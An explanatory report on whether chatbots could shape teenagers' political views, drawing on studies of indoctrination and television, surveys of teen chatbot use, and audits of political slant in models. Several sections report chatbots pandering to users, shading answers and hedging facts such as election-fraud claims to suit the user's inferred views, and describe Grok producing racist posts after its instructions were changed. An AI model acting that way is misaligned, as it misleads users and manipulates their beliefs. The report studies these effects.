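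The new economics volume included a warning that markets left to themselves cause waste, instability and widening income gaps. Students who had used it were more sceptical of free markets. They also trusted government officials more, thought bribery less necessary and rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unconstrained democracy. These effects were around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% to 58% of it.

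Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who came to hold a view because of the message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all their questions was 8%, and more than a quarter had rates above 20%. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 3% to 8% for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity barely changed, and their support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the wrong direction. There was no clear effect on voting or joining political groups, though students at a Beijing university had few chances to do either.

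Most of the evidence suggests that the students were not just repeating what they had learned to write in exams. The questions did not resemble exam questions, and the answers varied widely. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so students had not simply become more agreeable. The effects on political views were also similar among science students, for whom the Politics exam mattered much less. The low response rate is a weakness, as only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates took part. When the researchers surveyed 347 of those who had not responded, the effects were in the same direction on eight of twelve measures.

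The change also showed little sign of fading, since it was about as large among students who had left high school earlier as among the most recent leavers. But all of them still lived under the government that had commissioned the books, and newspapers and television carried similar messages, which may have done much to sustain the change.

The openly persuasive chatbot conversation about universal basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, roughly two to four times that of the textbooks, but this doesn't show that one conversation is more powerful than three years of lessons. The chatbot figure measures opinion on a single issue immediately after the conversation, while the textbook figure measures general views of government and the economy, in some cases years later. The textbook figure also captures only the difference between two sets of books approved by the same government.

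### Schooling under Nazism

A much longer record comes from Germany. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked seven questions about attitudes to Jews. Their sample was about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, living in 264 towns and cities. They classed people as committed antisemites if they gave answers at or next to the extreme on three of the questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

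About 10% of people born in the 1930s met that definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The gap was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics. People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the regime fell in 1945. The difference appeared in the surveys 51 and 61 years later, after German schools and governments had spent decades condemning what these people had learned as children.

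People born in the 1920s had spent more of their youth under the regime, and their attitudes were on average more hostile than those of other generations. Yet the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for units with very high casualties and died before they could be surveyed. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

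This is weaker evidence of cause than the Chinese study. Every German child of the 1930s went through the Nazi school system, so there is no group of the same age to compare them with. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, any of which might have affected their attitudes. Voigtländer and Voth's best answer is to compare areas by the vote shares of openly antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. They estimate that where those parties had won 10 percentage points more of the vote, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher in other generations. Propaganda that built on existing prejudice would produce that pattern, while war and defeat would not obviously do so.

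Local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members did not help predict this generation's extra antisemitism. The researchers infer that schools and youth organisations mattered more than broadcasting, but they could not test this directly because schools and youth organisations were the same everywhere.

If they are right, the most successful indoctrination on record worked largely by strengthening what local families already believed. That precedent gives more reason to worry about chatbots that flatter users' views than about chatbots with a political slant of their own. A chatbot could do lasting harm by agreeing with a prejudiced teenager, even if it never changed her mind.

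### Cartoons, soap operas and Silvio Berlusconi

Media without political content can also affect politics. In the early 1980s, the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial television network, later called Mediaset, that showed mostly foreign series, soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows. It carried no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi founded a party, Forza Italia, at the end of 1993 and won the election of March 1994.

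*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared places that could receive the network well in 1985 with places that could not. About half of Italians could receive it then, and almost all could by 1990. Because richer areas tended to get it first, the researchers compared municipalities within small areas and adjusted for how strong the signal would have been on flat ground. The remaining differences in signal strength depended mostly on which hills happened to stand between a town and a transmitter. After these adjustments, signal strength was unrelated to how towns had voted between 1976 and 1992.

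Towns where the early signal was one standard deviation stronger gave Forza Italia about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994. The difference lasted through five elections and was about 1 point in 2008, more than twenty years after those towns got a head start estimated at only about three years of extra viewing. In 2013 the effect on Forza Italia disappeared, and the same towns gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian.

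A stronger signal had no significant effect on the probability of voting for Forza Italia among people who were aged 10 to 24 in 1985, almost exactly the impressionable years. It raised that probability by 7.8 points among those who were under 10 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over.

Durante and colleagues attribute this to how much television each group watched, since children and older people had the largest shares of heavy viewers. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely. People aged 10 to 24 watched an average of 3.06 hours a day, slightly more than the 2.96 hours for people aged 55 and over. The way television affected each group may matter more than viewing time.

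As adults, the children with early access to Mediaset scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of one lower in literacy, and they were about 13 percentage points less likely to take an interest in politics. Berlusconi's party did best among less educated and less engaged voters, and the researchers argue that this was partly because he used simpler language than his rivals. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) adds that surveys gave no sign that viewers became more conservative. Mediaset seems to have made these children less skilled and less politically engaged as adults, and a politician who appealed to such voters later benefited.

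Older viewers got used to the channels. Once Mediaset introduced news, which favoured Berlusconi, older viewers with early access were 16.6 percentage points more likely to rely on it. The children with early access were not significantly more likely to do so.

### Civics lessons and an open internet

Ordinary civics teaching has a much less impressive record. In *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States* (1968), Kenneth Langton and Jennings compared members of the class of 1965 who had taken civics or American government with those who had not. The courses had almost no relation to students' political knowledge, interest, tolerance or trust in government. Langton and Jennings thought this was because the lessons mostly repeated what students had already learned elsewhere. Among Black students, however, the courses were associated with gains in knowledge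 and in the sense that they could influence politics, perhaps because more of the material was new to them.

Later research was somewhat more favorable. Niemi and Jane Junn, in *Civic Education* (1998), found that civics classes modestly raised students' knowledge of government. But a course that teaches the standard account of how a bill becomes law gives students little reason to change political sides.

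If students find most of what they hear in civics redundant, an influence should work better where its content is new. Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who had both worked on the textbook study, tested this by giving some university students in Beijing access to information that the Chinese government was hiding. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), they randomly assigned 1,800 students either to keep using the censored internet or to receive 18 months of free access to tools for getting around the censorship.

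Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them, and almost none of the students who used them spent any time on blocked foreign news sites. The experimenters also encouraged some students to visit Western news sites over four months, which made a large difference. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

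The students became more knowledgeable about censored events, more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more sceptical of the government. Across all outcomes, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile, or about 0.2 SD if the scores follow a bell curve. The students were no more likely to plan to protest, but they were more likely to plan graduate study abroad. They were already young adults and the study followed them for only 18 months, so it does not show what they will think in middle age.

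In the American Economic Association's summary of the work, Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look." Ruth's homework assignment tells her where to look. Without it, a chatbot on her phone that could explain both sides of the minimum wage debate might matter as little to her as an open internet did to most of the Beijing students.

### What the lasting cases have in common

Chinese textbooks and Nazi schooling had four features in common. The content favoured one side, children were exposed to it for years, it came with the authority of a school, and few people around them said anything different. Much the same is true of a parent who talks about politics often and consistently, and of Bennington College in the 1930s. American civics courses had the authority of a school but largely lacked the other three features.

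| Influence | One-sided politics | Length | Authority | Competing voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | Yes | Three school years | Government and exams | Online, but little read |
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Yes | Up to twelve years | Government and teachers | Suppressed |
| Early Mediaset | None until 1991 | About three extra years | None | Public television |
| American civics courses | Little | Usually a year or less | Teachers | Many |
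| A chatbot | Depends on the model | Possibly years, mostly not about politics | Uncertain | Many |

The list is a reasonable guide to how an institution gives children a particular set of political beliefs. It would not have predicted the Italian result, because Mediaset had no political message, no authority and a well-established competitor. The television study suggests that an influence on children's skills and interests can still have political effects under those conditions if it lasts long enough.

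It is also unclear how much exposure to competing views matters. Cantoni and colleagues found no significant difference in the textbooks' effect between students who followed foreign media and those who did not. In the Beijing experiment, most students with free access to other views did not look for them, which helps explain how the textbooks could succeed in the age of the internet. Access to other views may make little practical difference if students do not seek them out.

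A teenager's chatbot use meets these conditions only in part. It could easily go on for years, but most of it is about other things, and in the eight-week field experiment the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up politics, even though it was instructed to look for one. Whether its answers favour a side depends on the model. It is harder to judge how much authority a chatbot has. Nobody will test Ruth on what it told her, but she may copy its account of the minimum wage into work that her teacher marks, and she knows less than her teacher does, so she is less able to question it.

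A teenager who uses a chatbot also hears opinions from parents, friends, teachers and other sources on her phone. These limit the chatbot's influence only if they cover the same subject. Most 15-year-olds probably hear a good deal about presidents and parties, but much less about how a higher minimum wage affects employment. A chatbot may therefore have the most influence on specific policy opinions, which are the least likely to last.

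### Where the comparison breaks down

A chatbot's political influence would be more uneven than that of a state curriculum, which is compulsory and uniform. Every pupil in a Chinese province had to read the same chapter on markets and remember it for an exam, even those who found politics dull. A chatbot mostly answers what its user asks, so teenagers with no interest in politics may never bring it up, and two who do may get quite different answers because they phrased the question differently.

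The user also has more control. If Ruth doubts a claim, she can ask the chatbot for the evidence or for the best case on the other side, which no textbook would have let her do. But unlike a textbook, the chatbot can also reply to her doubts, which would make it a better teacher than any of these precedents or a better propagandist, depending on who controls it. Teachers can answer doubts too, although in many places they work under rules about political balance.

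Textbooks and school systems also tend to change slowly. Pupils in China used the same set of books for three years, and Nazi education kept one overriding aim for twelve years. Companies replace their chatbots' models far more often, and a teenager may use several at once. The effects will not build up if one model leans left on wages and its successor leans right, but they could if most models leaned the same way for years. That might happen if developers trained them on similar text and by similar methods.

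Mediaset's older viewers became attached to its channels when these offered only entertainment, before the slanted news began. A company could likewise let teenagers rely on its chatbot for homework for years, and try to influence their politics only once they were old enough to vote. The precedent is far from exact, because the Italian children did not carry over their viewing habits in this way, but a study of what chatbots tell teenagers today would miss such an influence.

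## How much do teenagers talk to chatbots about politics?

A chatbot mostly answers what its user asks, so its influence on a teenager's politics depends first on how often the teenager's questions touch on politics. Surveys show how many teenagers use chatbots and broadly what for. But the most detailed counts of political conversations come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they cover its users as a whole rather than teenagers specifically.

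### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

In September and October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Of those surveyed, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, about one in five to get news, and 12% to seek emotional support or advice.

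The latest British figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by the online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of the child users used chatbots daily, though it gives the 81% as a figure for ages 11 to 17.

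Researchers at the Digital Wellness Lab of Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025 (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*). The survey included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot.

| Survey | Whom the percentages describe | Daily use | Schoolwork or research | Company or support |
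|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | All US teenagers, 13–17 | About 30% | 54% have had help with schoolwork | 12% have sought emotional support or advice |
| Ofcom | UK chatbot users, 8–17 | 35% | 53% use them for schoolwork | 9% use them for company |
| Bickham and colleagues | US chatbot users, 13–17 | 36% | 61% often research a topic | 30% often socialize |
| Bickham and colleagues | Brazilian chatbot users, 13–17 | 46% | 80% often research a topic | 34% often socialize |
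| Bickham and colleagues | French chatbot users, 13–17 | 20% | 66% often research a topic | 13% often socialize |

Pew's daily figure is a share of all American teenagers, while the others are shares of chatbot users. If 81% of British children online use chatbots, and 35% of those users do so daily, then about 28% of British children online are daily users. That is close to Pew's figure, but the British sample includes children as young as eight, so the share among British teenagers is probably higher. The two American surveys differ more. Pew's numbers imply that nearly half of teenage users are daily users, compared with 36% in the Digital Wellness Lab's sample. Both American surveys are about a year old and may understate current use.

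In all three countries, many more teenagers often use chatbots to research a topic than to socialize. Among American users, 42% of boys and 30% of girls used chatbots daily, and boys were more likely to use them often for research. If chatbots affect adolescents' politics, they may therefore affect boys' more.

### News is a poor guide to politics

Pew's published list of chatbot uses has no separate entry for politics. The closest is news, but teenagers who get news from chatbots may not be asking about politics. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) found that British children aged 12 to 15 are mainly interested in news about music, film, celebrities and sport, rather than politics or international conflicts.

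These children also get their news mostly from elsewhere. Social media reached 78% of them, most often through TikTok (42%) and YouTube (38%), and 39% had watched television news. The report's overview gives a figure for AI tools only among people aged 16 and over, 21% of whom used them for news. Use was concentrated among younger adults, so it may well be common among older teenagers too. A 13-year-old who comes across a political story probably sees it first in a video. She might then ask a chatbot what it means, and a survey about sources of news could easily miss that.

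### The share of real conversations

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations from a single week on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the dates as 21 to 27 September. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the conversations, or some 25.

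Those shares rose as the election approached. On Election Day, 3 November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the broader count includes all the election conversations, other political talk made up about 5.2% of conversations in September and just under 5% on Election Day, so nearly all of the increase was talk about the election. Since 15-year-olds can't vote, the roughly 5% for other political talk is probably a better starting point for guessing how often they talk about politics with chatbots.

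Counting each request only by its main subject gives a much smaller number. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems of data that Anthropic had sorted this way, found that politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026. That placed it 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The share rose by about a fifth in eight states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

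The gap between 0.5% and 5.75% becomes substantial over several years. If a teenager has one conversation with a chatbot every day, about two a year would be mainly about politics at the lower rate. At the higher rate, about 21 a year would touch on politics, or about 105 between her thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays, though each might include only a sentence or two about it.

None of these figures are for minors. Anthropic's published shares do not separate users by age, and the company has restricted Claude.ai to adults. Many of them use it for work, and business operations, promotional writing and starting a business are among the most common subjects. Few 15-year-olds need help with these, so politics might take up a larger share of teenagers' use, though their low interest in political news suggests the opposite. The figures show that politics is a small but regular part of adults'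 chatbot use, but not whether it is a larger or smaller part for adolescents.

Free Systems also examined Claude's responses. Claude answered nearly half of political requests with an explanation, more than a fifth with an analysis or summary, and 3% with advice or a recommendation. If teenagers' conversations are similar, a chatbot that leaves out some considerations when explaining a disputed subject is a much bigger concern than one that tells them which party to support.

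### Homework as a route into politics

Ruth's question about the minimum wage is political, but a count of conversations about elections would miss it. A count by main subject might miss it too, because Anthropic's data has a separate category for homework. Homework accounted for more than 3.5% of American conversations, at least seven times the share for politics. The published totals don't show how much of that homework was about political topics such as immigration.

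Schoolwork includes many political questions that aren't labelled as political. A history pupil might ask whether the New Deal ended the Depression, or why European countries gave up their colonies. In civics she might ask what the Supreme Court is for, and in economics whether rent control works. A current-affairs assignment might be about policing or climate policy. Facts answer these questions only in part. The rest of the answer depends on which causes and consequences the writer thinks are important, and people on the left and right often disagree about that.

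Suppose half of Ruth's conversations are for schoolwork, a quarter of those are for history, civics or economics, and a third of those raise a question on which the parties disagree. One conversation in 24, or about 4%, would then have political content, even if none mentioned a candidate. These proportions are invented, but they show how homework alone could bring a teenager with little interest in politics close to the adult rate. The timing of her political conversations would also depend more on her classes than on elections.

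Homework also introduces politics to teenagers who would never raise the subject themselves. In Pew's survey, more than twice as many teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork as for news. School assignments may therefore be the most common way for teenagers who avoid politics to read several paragraphs about it.

One in ten American teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% a little, while 45% had not used one for schoolwork. At least around four in ten had used one to research a topic, the closest of Pew's categories to what Ruth did. Any political effect that depends on repeated exposure would be concentrated in the tenth who use chatbots most, who may differ from their classmates in other ways.

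A student may also hand in a political answer without taking much of it in. Someone who asks for an explanation probably reads it, but someone who asks for a finished report may only skim it, which would reduce the chatbot's influence on her opinions. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on how people use Claude that coursework conversations produced documents and reports (21%) about as often as explanations (20%). Those figures cover users of all ages, and many of the students are presumably at university. In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often.

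School rules could reduce this exposure. Education Week reported that in September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so it would not apply to a 15-year-old in high school, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Districts have much less control over what a student does on her own phone in the evening, when she is likely to be writing the essay, so the bans may reduce supervised use in class more than unsupervised use at home.

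### Identity and fairness

Teenagers also raise political questions outside schoolwork. A 16-year-old with a weekend job might ask whether it is fair that an older colleague earns more for the same work. A girl might complain that her brother can stay out later than she can, or a boy might ask why his family's religion disapproves of his gay friend. They wouldn't call this politics, and a system that sorts conversations by subject might not either. Yet the answers could influence what they think about wages, the roles of men and women, or gay rights.

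Personal conversations are common enough for this to matter. Among teenage chatbot users in the United States and Brazil, about a third often used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, compared with 14% in France. Over 30% of American and Brazilian users often sought advice on topics such as health and planning for college. Chatbots can also introduce teenagers to subjects they had not thought of. In Brazil, 68% of users often used them to discover new topics, compared with 42% in the United States and 23% in France.

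In all three countries, more than half of these teenagers had also sought advice from parents or peers on the same topics. So a chatbot's view of a family argument would often be one of several they heard, though the survey can't show which influenced them most.

### What surveys miss and companies know

All the survey figures depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour. About half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. Self-reports about political content are likely to be less accurate, because a teenager would have to remember what she asked over several months and recognise an essay on the New Deal as political.

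Surveys also don't contain the conversations themselves, and researchers who obtain some of the text may have only the young person's side. Children of the Digital Age describes an earlier study that recorded what young people typed into various apps, but not what the apps replied. Researchers could use such records to measure how often politics came up, but not whether the answers favoured a side.

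Chatbot companies have both sides of each conversation, along with its time and the account it came from, but they don't always know the user's age. A teenager who gives an adult's date of birth or uses a parent's account appears in the records as an adult, so data on teenage accounts would miss some teenagers. Companies could estimate ages from how people write and what they ask about, but the estimates would sometimes be wrong.

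Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that data on real conversations is concentrated in a handful of labs. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies, Anthropic ran them on samples of conversations, and the groups analysed the combined results. Anthropic says in a technical account of the pilot that its staff checked every group of results for privacy problems before sharing it. Researchers could study adolescents in the same way without reading any child's messages, if the company had many teenage users and could estimate their ages reasonably well.

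Such a study would need to count people as well as conversations. A share of 5.75% could mean that every user raises politics about once in 17 conversations, or that 6% of users talk about little else. A slanted chatbot would expose nearly all its users to a little of its slant in the first case, and a few users to a great deal of it in the second, though most of those few would probably have firm views already. The published totals fit either pattern, but a company could tell them apart by counting how many teenage users raised a disputed political question in a school year, how often they did so, and how many of those conversations were for homework.

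Regulators can collect other evidence without the companies' help. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announces that its researchers will set up fictional accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and observe what social media and video services show those accounts. Ofcom is also researching chatbot services. A researcher posing as a 15-year-old could ask a chatbot about the minimum wage and record the reply, but would not learn how many real 15-year-olds ask about it.

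## Which way do chatbots lean, and do they agree with whoever is asking?

Without instructions to persuade, most chatbots lean somewhat to the left when answering American political questions. They also tend to adjust their answers towards what the user seems to believe. The measured size of each effect depends on the model and on how researchers ask, and some of the best-known figures come from tests unlike most adults' conversations with chatbots.

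### Where slant comes from

Slant can enter at any stage of a chatbot's development, starting with the text it learns from. If most articles in that text discuss the minimum wage in terms of poverty, and few in terms of small employers' costs, the chatbot will probably explain it that way too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests why ordinary training might produce views that Americans see as liberal. Models learn to favour sources such as scientific journals, health agencies and established newspapers, and on climate change and tariffs the expert consensus is closer to the Democrats' position. The training text also comes from all over the world, and in most English-speaking countries even conservatives widely accept public health care.

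The politics of the people who rate a model's answers may add to its slant, but they can't fully explain it. The essay cites a 2024 study in which researchers trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, only to prefer true statements. The reward models still leaned modestly left. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, so their ratings may make a chatbot sycophantic as well as slanted.

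Developers can then change a chatbot's politics through its standing instructions. Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, according to Fortune (2025). When Grok made "white genocide" claims in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed because the claims were so out of place, but they would probably have missed a change that only affected which facts Grok mentioned about South African land reform. Two months later, xAI altered Grok's instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*).

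Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the slant of what they find matters too. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that this steers users towards state-run media, which are free to read, because so much of the Western press is behind paywalls. It cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. This kind of slant favours outlets that publish for free, so it need not lean left or right.

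### How far left, and by whose measure

Researchers were reporting a left lean well before the current models came out. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a 2023 study in which a Stanford team compared nine models' answers to nearly 1,500 survey questions with the American public's. The leading models' answers were closest to those of educated liberals. But few people give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey, so more recent audits have used questions that users might ask.

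In the largest of these, published in May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to compare the answers head to head, without telling them which model had written each. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a larger lean, but the Democrats' agreement is better evidence because they had less reason to complain.

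One answer, from an Alibaba model, was that the death penalty should be abolished because "human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning, although it contained no false statement.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI were rated second most slanted, despite the company's promises of unbiased answers. Raters, particularly Republicans, saw less slant when a model was asked to be neutral. The method is limited because people may see a plain fact as partisan, as the paper's abstract acknowledges.

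A Washington Post test in June 2026 produced much more dramatic figures. It put more than two dozen questions to six models and counted how often each gave only left-wing arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 7% of the time and otherwise presented both sides. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-wing arguments in half its answers. Much of the slant is probably unintended, since even Gab's and xAI's models gave such answers. But Grok took an exclusively right-wing position on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's and may reflect a deliberate change on that topic.

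*AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's reprint of the article, explains that the Post had asked for answers of no more than 30 words. That limit leaves little room for a second side. The LessWrong essay's author repeated the test on two of the models, removing the Post's conditions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-wing arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-wing arguments only |
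|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about length or style | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Fringe questions had an answer that few people on one side would defend, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. When the author applied a stricter standard to the remaining answers, a milder lean reappeared. About two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left of centre, though only about a tenth were solidly left-wing. About 81% of Claude's answers were even-handed. Other AI models did most of this scoring, and the author checked samples by hand.

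The essay argues that virtually no real users write prompts like the Post's, which also asked for language at a ninth-grade level. But Ruth is about the age of a ninth-grader, and a 15-year-old who wants something short and simple to hand in might well ask for the same thing. The essay also reports signs that the word "essay" in the Post's instructions made answers more one-sided, perhaps because models associate essays with arguing a case, though the difference was within the margin of error. If it is real, a student who asks for an essay on the minimum wage will tend to get a more one-sided answer than one who asks how the minimum wage works.

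### A history lesson with a slight slant

Shu and colleagues tested whether slant of this kind changes what readers think. They had 1,912 American adults read short accounts of the five-day Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia text. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, or from a liberal or a conservative point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. Readers then gave opinions on related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice.

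On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who had read the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57. This difference of 0.14 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to being more liberal than about 56% of it. The deliberately liberal summaries made readers more liberal by 0.28 SD, and the deliberately conservative ones made them more conservative by 0.13 SD.

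The result for the ordinary summaries is fragile. It was statistically significant for the whole sample, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. This might be because smaller groups give less precise estimates, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The comparison shows only that GPT-4o's text had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, not which text was closer to neutral.

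In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, said they had chosen obscure events on purpose. He expected no effect for the attacks of September 11, 2001, because most adults already have firm views about them. Many more events are obscure to a 15-year-old, and her homework covers events she hasn't studied yet. On the other hand, the readers in the experiment read only two short texts and answered questions straight afterwards. Karell thought such small effects might accumulate over many uses, but the experiment didn't test this.

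### When the chatbot can tell who is asking

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that a model's slant, which all these tests treat as fixed, depends heavily on who is asking. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the questioner, the models' answers were closer to those of real Democrats than to those of real Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding one sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican lowered that range to between 14% and 43%. A claim to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

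Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that part of the usual left lean is itself sycophancy. When asked which answer the unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked who the questioner probably was, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, so they may be giving the answers that academics supposedly like. However, a left-leaning model might also name the Democratic answer as the one people want, and models' self-reports are weak evidence of how they work. The shift for the progressive Democrat is small partly because a model already close to the Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further.

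The same model can give a conservative and a liberal noticeably different answers. In an early example, Tomo Lazovich reports that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give left-leaning users more positive statements about left-leaning public figures. MIT researchers collected 16 million model answers about the 2024 election and found that a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" could sway them (Fortune, 2025).

Ruth probably won't say which party she supports before asking about the minimum wage. But she may not need to, because ChatGPT's memory feature uses past conversations to tailor new answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how this affects the political information ChatGPT gives in real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November, the last days before the midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users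 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

The participants first reported their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

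The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If two answers without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.7 (invented figures), memory would account for only the extra 0.1. The real excess was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD on average. These SDs measure the spread of the chatbot's answers, not of people's opinions, so they can't be compared with the effects in persuasion experiments.

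The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in the answers' tone or sources, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who asked about tariffs might both get accurate answers, but one answer might put higher prices first and the other protected jobs.

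CITP calls these results preliminary. They may understate personalization, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Still, the shift was small, and it appeared in adults' accounts in the final days of a campaign. Those adults' earlier conversations may have been more political than a teenager's would be.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University report a much stronger effect. They used another AI model in place of human participants. It played five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The characters argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology, though it was clear from their opinions. The researchers ran every combination 100 times in January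 and February 2026.

The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters. About 95% of Grok's recommendations for outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right went to the two conservative characters.

The researchers ended each conversation with the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT plainly said no in more than 85% of replies to the liberal and centrist characters, but in only about 60% to 70% of replies to the most conservative one. In the rest, it usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before stating that there was no credible evidence. Its answers hardly varied on what mainly causes global warming or whether vaccines do more harm than good. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that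 chatbots adapt most where they can hedge without saying anything clearly false.

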